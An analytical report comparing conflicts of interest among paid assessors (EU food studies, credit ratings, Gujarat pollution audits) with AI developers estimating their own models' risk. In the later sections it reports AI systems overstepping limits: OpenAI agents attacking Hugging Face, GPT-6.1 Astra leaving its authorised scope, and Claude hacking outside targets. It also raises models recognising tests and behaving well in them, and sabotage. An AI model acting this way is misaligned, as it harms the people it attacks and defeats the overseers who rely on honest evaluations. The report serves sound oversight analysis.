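The EU addressed this in a 2019 reform of the food regulation, which took effect in March 2021, too late for the glyphosate application. Companies must now notify EFSA of each study they commission to support an application, including its title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must report the same study separately, which makes it harder for a company to hide a study. If an application omits a notified study or includes one that nobody notified, EFSA rejects the application unless the company has a valid reason. The company can apply again, but the assessment then starts only six months after the company has supplied what was missing.

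The reform also requires EFSA to publish the studies behind an application. Companies can ask to keep some commercial details secret, such as parts of a manufacturing process, but not details that matter to the safety assessment. The public can comment on the studies and point out others that the company missed. When a company seeks to renew an approval, EFSA must also consult the public on the design of its planned studies. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study to check the evidence.

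These rules deal better with hidden studies than with badly chosen ones. A company still chooses and pays the laboratory, and a laboratory outside the EU must report its studies only if its country has an agreement with the EU. An AI developer that runs a dangerous-capability test ten times and reports only the mildest result poses the same problem as a company that withholds an unfavorable rat study. A register could expose this if developers had to enter each test before running it. But there is often no outside laboratory to make a second entry, so an estimating body would need access to the developer's computer logs to check whether the register was complete.

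## Credit ratings, pollution audits and who pays the assessor

The European Food Safety Authority relies on studies that the applicant pays for. Similarly, companies usually pay for their own credit ratings.

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a letter grade from AAA, the safest, down to C. The debt is often a bond, which is a loan that investors can trade. The company or government that sells the bond is called the issuer. Agencies publish most of their ratings and revise them as the issuer's finances change, and bank regulators and private investors use the same grades. Ratings are therefore probably the closest product to a published, regularly updated AI risk estimate, although a letter grade doesn't include a probability or a time period.

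### Why issuers began to pay

John Moody published the first securities ratings for sale in April 1909, in a printed volume. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields, the returns that investors demand. No regulation mentioned the ratings at the time, so investors evidently used them because they found the information useful.

For about sixty years, readers of credit ratings paid for them. According to the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, readers lost interest after the crash of 1929, which the agencies had done little to anticipate, and the business stagnated for decades. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and its rival S&P followed in 1974.

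The reason rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers is not settled. One possible cause is the high-speed photocopier, which let investors share a ratings manual that only one of them had bought. Another is that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions and so were willing to pay for them. A body that publishes AI risk estimates openly would find it even harder to charge readers, because anyone could read the estimates for free. Someone else would have to fund it, and AI developers have both the money and the strongest interest in the result.

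### What happened to S&P's ratings

The four-year gap between the two agencies created a natural experiment. From 1970 to 1974 Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both often rated the same bond. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's grade as the benchmark and measured how far S&P's grades moved relative to it:

effect = (S&P − Moody's) after the switch − (S&P − Moody's) before it.

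A recession or a change in accounting rules would affect both agencies' ratings and largely cancel out.

The sample consisted of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Its ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. In their 2011 summary of the study, the researchers put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

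S&P raised its ratings only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees, or whose credit quality was low enough that the issuer had more to gain from a better grade, which is the pattern a conflict of interest would produce.

Bonsall (2014) interprets the same episode differently in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*. A contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information, so the higher ratings could be better informed rather than biased. He found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default (failure to pay what the issuer owes) relative to agencies paid by investors.

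Both findings can be true. An agency that learns more about its clients may become better at telling safe bonds from risky ones while also rating them all slightly too high. In forecasting terms, its skill improves and its reliability gets worse. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with what later happened to the bonds, so their result cannot show that the new ratings were wrong. Bonsall's result does not rule out a bias towards high grades.

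Bonsall's most relevant point for an AI risk body is that payment brought access to private information. But the body can get such information without taking the company's money if a law requires the company to hand it over, as EU law does with safety studies.

Charging the users instead doesn't remove the problem, because users have interests too. An investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high, and one who has bet against it would like a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants who produced ratings for investors leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. A bank that has rebuilt its payments around one AI agent and funds the estimates of that agent's risk would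 be in a similar position to the bondholder.

### More AAA than the model allowed

The 1974 switch moved ratings by a fraction of a category, but the ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis were wrong by much more.

A CDO is a pool of loans or other debts that a bank divides into slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after all the others are gone. Whether the top tranche deserves AAA depends on how large it is. Rating agencies simulate the losses of the pool many times and look for the loss rate x that satisfies

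P(losses exceed x) = D,

where D is the highest chance of default that the agency allows for AAA. In simplified form, the AAA tranche can then be as large as 1 − x. If an agency allowed a 0.5% chance of default and its simulation gave a 0.5% chance of losses above 30%, it could rate 70% of the CDO AAA.

Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), using the records of one of the three big agencies. For each CDO, they compared the AAA share that the agency's model supported with the share the agency approved. The agency approved a larger AAA share than its model supported in 84% of cases. On average, it gave AAA ratings to a further 12.1% of the CDO.

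The agency increased the AAA share most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model, the model supported 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, where about 85% was AAA, the agency added almost nothing. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance and other protections could not justify the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. If the additions had reflected sound judgement that the model lacked, these CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

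The agency had also relaxed the standard itself. Only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs from before April 2007 met the agency's stated limit on default risk for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, two grades below AA, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth $86 billion less.

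These numbers show that the ratings were too generous by the agency's own rules, but not why. The study has no comparison group of CDOs whose ratings were paid for by investors. US officials who examined more than two million of the agencies' emails found little beyond a few embarrassing messages. The models may also have relied on bad assumptions, for instance about house prices and how many borrowers would default together, and changing who paid would not have corrected any that everyone shared.

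However, the way banks bought ratings does suggest a reason. The agencies gave them free access to the rating software, so a bank often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. A bank usually needed particular grades to sell the securities. If it could not agree with the agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. This practice, called ratings shopping, can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make honest errors and conclude that 60%, 65% and 70% of a CDO deserves AAA. The bank hires the third, so investors see only the 70% figure.

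Agencies that fear losing business can also raise their ratings to match a competitor's. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* looked for signs of this in CDOs. Moody's and S&P often disagreed widely about how likely the underlying loans were to default together, yet they usually approved AAA tranches of the same size. AAA tranches rated by both agencies were also more likely to default than those rated by only one, which would not be explained by issuers choosing the most favorable rating alone. A second rating therefore gave no protection, because both agencies were competing for the same client. If AI developers can choose among several evaluators, agreement among them may be equally weak evidence that their risk estimates are accurate.

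### When a rating has legal force

Regulators gave the ratings more weight by writing them into their rules. After the crisis, the US Federal Reserve reviewed its regulations and found 46 references to ratings, as CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings* records. Most were in the rules on how much capital banks must hold, according to the law firm Orrick's *Section 939A*. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

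When a regulation refers to credit ratings, a downgrade can force banks to sell bonds. Suppose a bank must hold $2 of capital for every $100 of AAA bonds and $8 for every $100 of BBB bonds. A bank with $1 billion of AAA bonds needs $20 million of capital. If an agency downgrades the bonds to BBB, the bank needs $80 million. Unless it can find another $60 million, it has to sell bonds, and other banks that hold the same bonds may have to do the same. Their sales push the price down and cause losses for holders who had no other reason to sell. A fund that may hold only top-rated bonds can't avoid selling by raising more capital.

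The rule in effect turns the agency's estimate into a decision. Two banks with different costs and losses might sensibly respond differently to the same estimate, but when the agency changes a rating, it in effect decides for both. The agency also has a reason to delay a justified downgrade, since it will get the blame for the sales that follow.

A high rating also becomes valuable whether or not it is accurate. In the example, AAA saves the bank $60 million of capital even if nobody at the bank believes it. Such a bank wants a favourable rating more than an accurate one, and so does an issuer hoping to sell to it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings is more likely to have distorted them than who pays for them. The S&P switch is some evidence that who pays matters too, because the rules treated the two agencies alike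 and so cannot explain why one agency's ratings rose relative to the other's.

The same could happen with AI risk estimates. Suppose the law required developers to withdraw any model with more than a 3% estimated chance of causing a defined harm. If a model were estimated at 3.1%, lowering the estimate by 0.2 percentage points would be worth as much to its developer as the whole model, although the change would barely matter to anyone deciding whether to use it. A deployer who programs its own agent to switch off above a threshold creates much less pressure to lower the estimate, because the consequence falls only on that deployer, who chose the threshold.

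### Taking ratings out of the rules

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required every federal agency to replace references to credit ratings in its regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. The work took years, and at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, the changes to rules on securities dealers' finances did not take effect until July 2014.

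The Act bound federal agencies, but the states regulate insurance. Since 2004, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the state regulators, has automatically converted most ratings of the bonds insurers hold into its own official risk grades, so that it doesn't have to assess every bond itself. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities got their grades this way in 2024. NAIC staff have warned against relying on ratings "blindly", and a working group hopes to adopt a procedure for checking the rating agencies by the end of 2026.

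Insurers have bought many more bonds with private ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see but which still count towards capital requirements. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* summarises a June 2026 study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of 650 US life insurers, whose privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to lose value seriously within a year as publicly rated bonds of the same grade. Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found privately rated bonds about three steps riskier on the rating scale than their grade implied.

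Realtid also reports that Egan-Jones, one of the agencies that specialise in private ratings, issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or nearly 130 each. Its founder, Sean Egan, attributes this output to investment in technology and says the company brings competition to a market that three firms dominate.

Secrecy is one plausible cause of the inflated grades, since outsiders cannot criticise a rating they never see. But smaller agencies issue most of the private ratings, so the studies may partly reflect differences between agencies. The studies are still a reason not to let developers show a regulator a confidential risk estimate in exchange for lighter rules.

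Removing automatic triggers creates another problem, because officials without thresholds set in advance can justify almost any response, as at L'Aquila. A regulator can keep the threshold and still avoid the worst of the rating problem if crossing it starts a prompt review, with published reasons, instead of an automatic ban. This would be hard for insurance regulators, with 152,000 securities to review, but an AI regulator would have far fewer leading models.

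### The board that Congress left to the SEC

Removing ratings from regulations left issuers free to choose their rater. HousingWire reported that in 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop ratings shopping, in which issuers go from one agency to the next in search of a AAA rating. The amendment would have created a board, supervised by the SEC, to assign an agency to each new financial product for its first rating.

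The final Act weakened the Senate's plan. Under US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC first had to study the idea for up to two years. It then had to set up an assignment system for CDOs and similar products, but only "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". If it acted, it had to use the Senate's plan unless it judged another system better.

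SEC staff wrote the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), which appeared in December of that year. It compared an assignment system with two alternatives, encouraging agencies to publish ratings that nobody had ordered and paying agencies in other ways. According to Orrick, it recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the options. Its cover states that the Commission had expressed no view. The roundtable took place in May 2013, but the SEC has not created the board, so nobody knows how the board would have affected ratings.

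### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat tested assigning auditors to factories in a randomised trial. In 1996 its High Court had ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Under this scheme, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

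As safeguards, the court had required auditors to be qualified and to get a new certificate every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificate for false reports. The plants, the auditors and the board still all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

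Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Three things changed for the first group:

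- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

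Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors working under those rules had reported airborne particles within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. The re-checks found 59% above the limit. Auditors had apparently chosen numbers that met the standard without looking suspiciously good. CDO issuers had a similar incentive to reach the AAA threshold, and a fixed legal limit on an AI risk estimate would create one too.

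Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new rules, which stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors, this fell by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

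About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. It came mainly from water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also made the difference look larger. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

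The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They cut pollution more because they faced a greater risk of penalties. The board threatened to close a plant or had its electricity cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The board kept the power to penalise plants throughout, and the auditors only measured pollution.

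### What the trial cannot separate

Every plant in the first group got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency would win more work even at a fixed fee. Randomly assigned auditors who were paid less than the cost of the work would be tempted to invent readings.

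Re-checks matter because a plant can still offer a bribe. Suppose, as an invented case, that an audit team does 15 audits a year at 45,000 rupees each and would lose all of them if caught. With a 20% chance of a re-check that exposes the lie, the expected cost of a false report is

0.2 × 15 × 45,000 = 135,000 rupees,

three times the fee for the audit. Without re-checks, it is close to zero.

Two comparisons give some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution had been falling under the new rules, then jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors who had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules also reported more accurately at other plants under those rules. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could have caused these changes.

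The state then adopted only part of the package. Since 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them, and the fee is fixed. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that officials still had not introduced on-site re-checks and instead reviewed the auditors' reports themselves. The trial does not show how well this reduced version works. Even the full version ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over time.

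Other states had trouble copying even the reduced version. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar rules but had no existing system of outside auditors to reform, and neither adopted them. Cost was not obviously the obstacle, since Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant against benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water.

### When the harm may never come

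Gujarat's re-checkers could visit the same chimney ten days after the auditor and take the same measurement. Investors cannot re-measure a bond's chance of default, but they eventually see whether it defaults. Still, the agency that Griffin and Tang studied departed from its own standards for about ten years before losses exposed the flaws in its CDO ratings. A severe AI harm may not happen in that time, or ever, whether or not the estimate was accurate.

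Re-checks could still work for some of the evidence behind an AI risk estimate. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the tests for dangerous abilities if it had the same model and the same access. Repeating the tests would not check the judgement that turns their results into a probability. A second panel of experts might make its own estimate from the same evidence, but if the panels disagreed, that would not show which was right.

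Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Some of these, such as METR, depend on developers for access, so a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. An assessor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. For a similar problem in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments would save work but give assessors and developers more time to become close.

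Paying for accuracy would be harder still. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, an estimator who publishes 0.1% will score slightly better than one who publishes 1% in every year without a catastrophe. A funder who paid yearly bonuses for accuracy would therefore reward the less accurate estimator in 99 years out of 100, on average.

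## AI developers that estimate their own risk

The most detailed assessments of advanced AI models come from their developers, and the executives who approve an assessment also decide whether to release the model. This makes the assessors less independent than rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors, which took money from the companies they assessed but were separate firms.

### Who writes and who decides at Anthropic

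Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, follows rules that it wrote for itself. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use and certain more dangerous models that only employees use. It must assess how much risk remains, after safeguards, from at least four sources: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, automated research, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

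The work goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, approve the report. They decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company goes ahead with its plans for the models.
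4. They send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of the board.

In the third step, the same two people approve the estimate and choose the response, a combination that separation is meant to prevent. The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it, although the board must approve any changes.

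Anthropic's policy requires full outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the risk report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments can come after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move outside review earlier. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

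Anthropic's employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the full report, and employees can report violations anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

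Anthropic dropped the general pledge in version 3.0, of February 2026, on the grounds that total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one can no longer do research on the strongest models.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to release is probably greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing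 so.

An invented example shows both the sense in Anthropic's argument and its danger. Suppose five developers each impose an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year. The total is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

If one of the five developers stops, the total risk falls only from 4.9% to 3.9%. Each developer can truthfully report that most of the risk would remain without it, and if all five continue for that reason, the total doesn't fall at all. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to state the absolute risk of its models as well. When the comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. An estimating body could publish both the total and each developer's share, and regulators would mainly need the total.

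In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly. He still considers it a broken promise that other people had relied on, and expects it to make future agreements between developers and governments harder.

### OpenAI's rules and the two Astra models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates advice from decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence about a model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee, for whom the advisers work, then decides and can overrule them. The board can reverse that decision.

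OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

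On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level, and began releasing it two days later. It restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had classified what Astra could do, but it had not estimated how likely a damaging attack was. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version. Outsiders without special access could check whether the public version refused their requests, but they could not repeat the tests behind the classification.

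David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's report on Astra's safety, resigned in October and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Mowshowitz thinks the report already contained plenty of alarming findings. If he is right, OpenAI's interests influenced what it did about the risk more than what it disclosed.

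OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a finding about the model's behaviour, and the public again received no estimate of the probability of harm. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account of how bad the results were and whether safety was the only reason for the decision. OpenAI did give up a product launch, which makes a purely cosmetic motive less likely.

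### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The change came between the launches of Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that known faults are likely to do little harm, and that monitoring would probably stop many kinds of sabotage. Another claim is that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four weaker arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each argument that such misalignment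 is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Weak arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not share a flaw. In an invented example, the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4 (20%), and three independent findings each halve them, bringing them to 1 to 32 (about 3%). If instead all three findings could be wrong for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests and behaving well in them, together they may count for no more than one finding, which would lower the odds only to 1 to 8 (about 11%). Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

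The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which adds little independence.

Anthropic then released Opus 5.5. This broke no rule, because the policy does not require a particular response to either rating. Outsiders can read 186 pages of argument, far more than most companies publish, but they cannot tell whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, or how much the risk rose. Nobody will ever be able to check the rating against what happens.

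The August report contained a second correction. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with dangerous things such as chemical and biological weapons. It retroactively raised its rating for known kinds of these weapons. Readers of the earlier report could not have found the gap, so the correction depended on Anthropic noticing the gap and choosing to disclose it.

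### How the conflict of interest can act

A developer's estimate of its own risk can change its market value by billions of dollars. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If bad news about a model lowered that value by 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which led a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the sale.

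The clearest documented case of a shifting standard is the threshold for automated AI research. The February policy described it as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to reach because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster but other sources of progress slow down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

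Anthropic sensibly explains the July change by saying that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, which a constant pace does not indicate. But both clarifications made the threshold harder to cross while the company was getting closer to it. Crossing it can make outside review compulsory, and the two remaining promises to delay could then apply. Anthropic (2026) had already admitted in February that ruling out having crossed an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

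Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August report, wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In November METR, which had investigated the question inside the company, estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its threshold.

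The two figures do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, METR compared progress with an earlier period, and several months had passed. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate also spans the threshold. With evidence this uncertain, whoever interprets the rule has a lot of freedom. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

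The choice of tests also affects the result. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. Such tests can make a model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic thought a large error unlikely. The company has since warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Using multiple-choice rather than open questions can also change a score. A developer might pick weak tests on purpose, but this remains only a possibility.

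Anthropic has also loosened requirements that it did not meet. In 2024 it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy, then extended the limit to six months. It argued that the short interval had led to rushed work, which may well be true. The review that covered this delay also found that some tests did not establish the safety margin the policy required, and Anthropic replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement. A company could also hold back a bad finding until after a product launch or a sale of shares, but there is no documented case of either company doing so.

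Developers have the most room for influence at the publication stage. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report, so readers know when something is missing, but they would still not know about a test that the report never mentioned.

Developers also choose how to describe an incident. After Claude hacked outside targets, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that includes this episode.

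None of these examples proves that money or competition changed an estimate. Griffin and Tang could show that a rating agency went beyond what its own model supported because they had both the model's result and the rating the agency approved. Nobody outside the AI developers has the equivalent information about their risk estimates. If Anthropic published the rating its specialists first proposed next to the one its executives approved, outsiders could look for a similar gap.

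### The case for letting developers do it

Developers have evidence that nobody else has. They can study models before release, read records of how employees use them, and see how training changed the models' behaviour. An outside body would probably not have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Developers' strongest models are also often unavailable to the public, so an estimate based only on public models would be out of date from the start.

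Developers can also act fastest. OpenAI could stop work on a model as soon as a test went badly, while an outside body would have to obtain the evidence, assess it and persuade someone with authority. For example, METR's review of one section of the February 2026 Risk Report appeared on 8 May.

The companies' record includes decisions that cost them money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists several, including the delay of its Mythos model, very strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training its next model from November to January, and he wrote of "costly delays". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will use the extra six weeks to move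 technical staff to safety work and protect its models better against theft. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. This makes the pause weaker evidence that Anthropic puts safety before its commercial interests, although the pause may still be sincere, and a delay can be expensive even if investors approve of it. Amodei also described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, so it reveals little about how Anthropic acts when it estimates that a risk is high.

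Voluntary disclosure is perhaps better evidence of good faith. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but changed his mind after the August one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it had no duty to disclose, provided that it is not leaving out the worst ones without saying so.

A developer can be careful and still publish inaccurate estimates. Its willingness to make sacrifices doesn't show whether a stated risk is close to the true one, which is what a deployer needs to know. Anthropic also assesses its own progress. In October it said it had met one of its safety goals nearly three months early, after comparing the results of its automated search for ways around its filters with the findings of outside participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original goal and the dates, so readers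 can at least compare the result with the company's promise.

### What outside reviewers changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft, so METR could see the text that the public version would leave out.

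The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a report dated 11 February 2026 and a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed both. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the March version, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts needed more analysis. METR accepted that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly about how much the evidence could support, because the model might recognise that it was being tested and the tests might have missed some bad behaviour.

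METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to resemble the March version. METR published both reviews, each with an appendix on how they differ. Without the first review, readers would see only the improved report and could not tell what Anthropic had been prepared to publish before hearing from a reviewer.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, where Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this source was very low. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That version already took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR advised readers to use the original review because it assessed the report as METR first received it.

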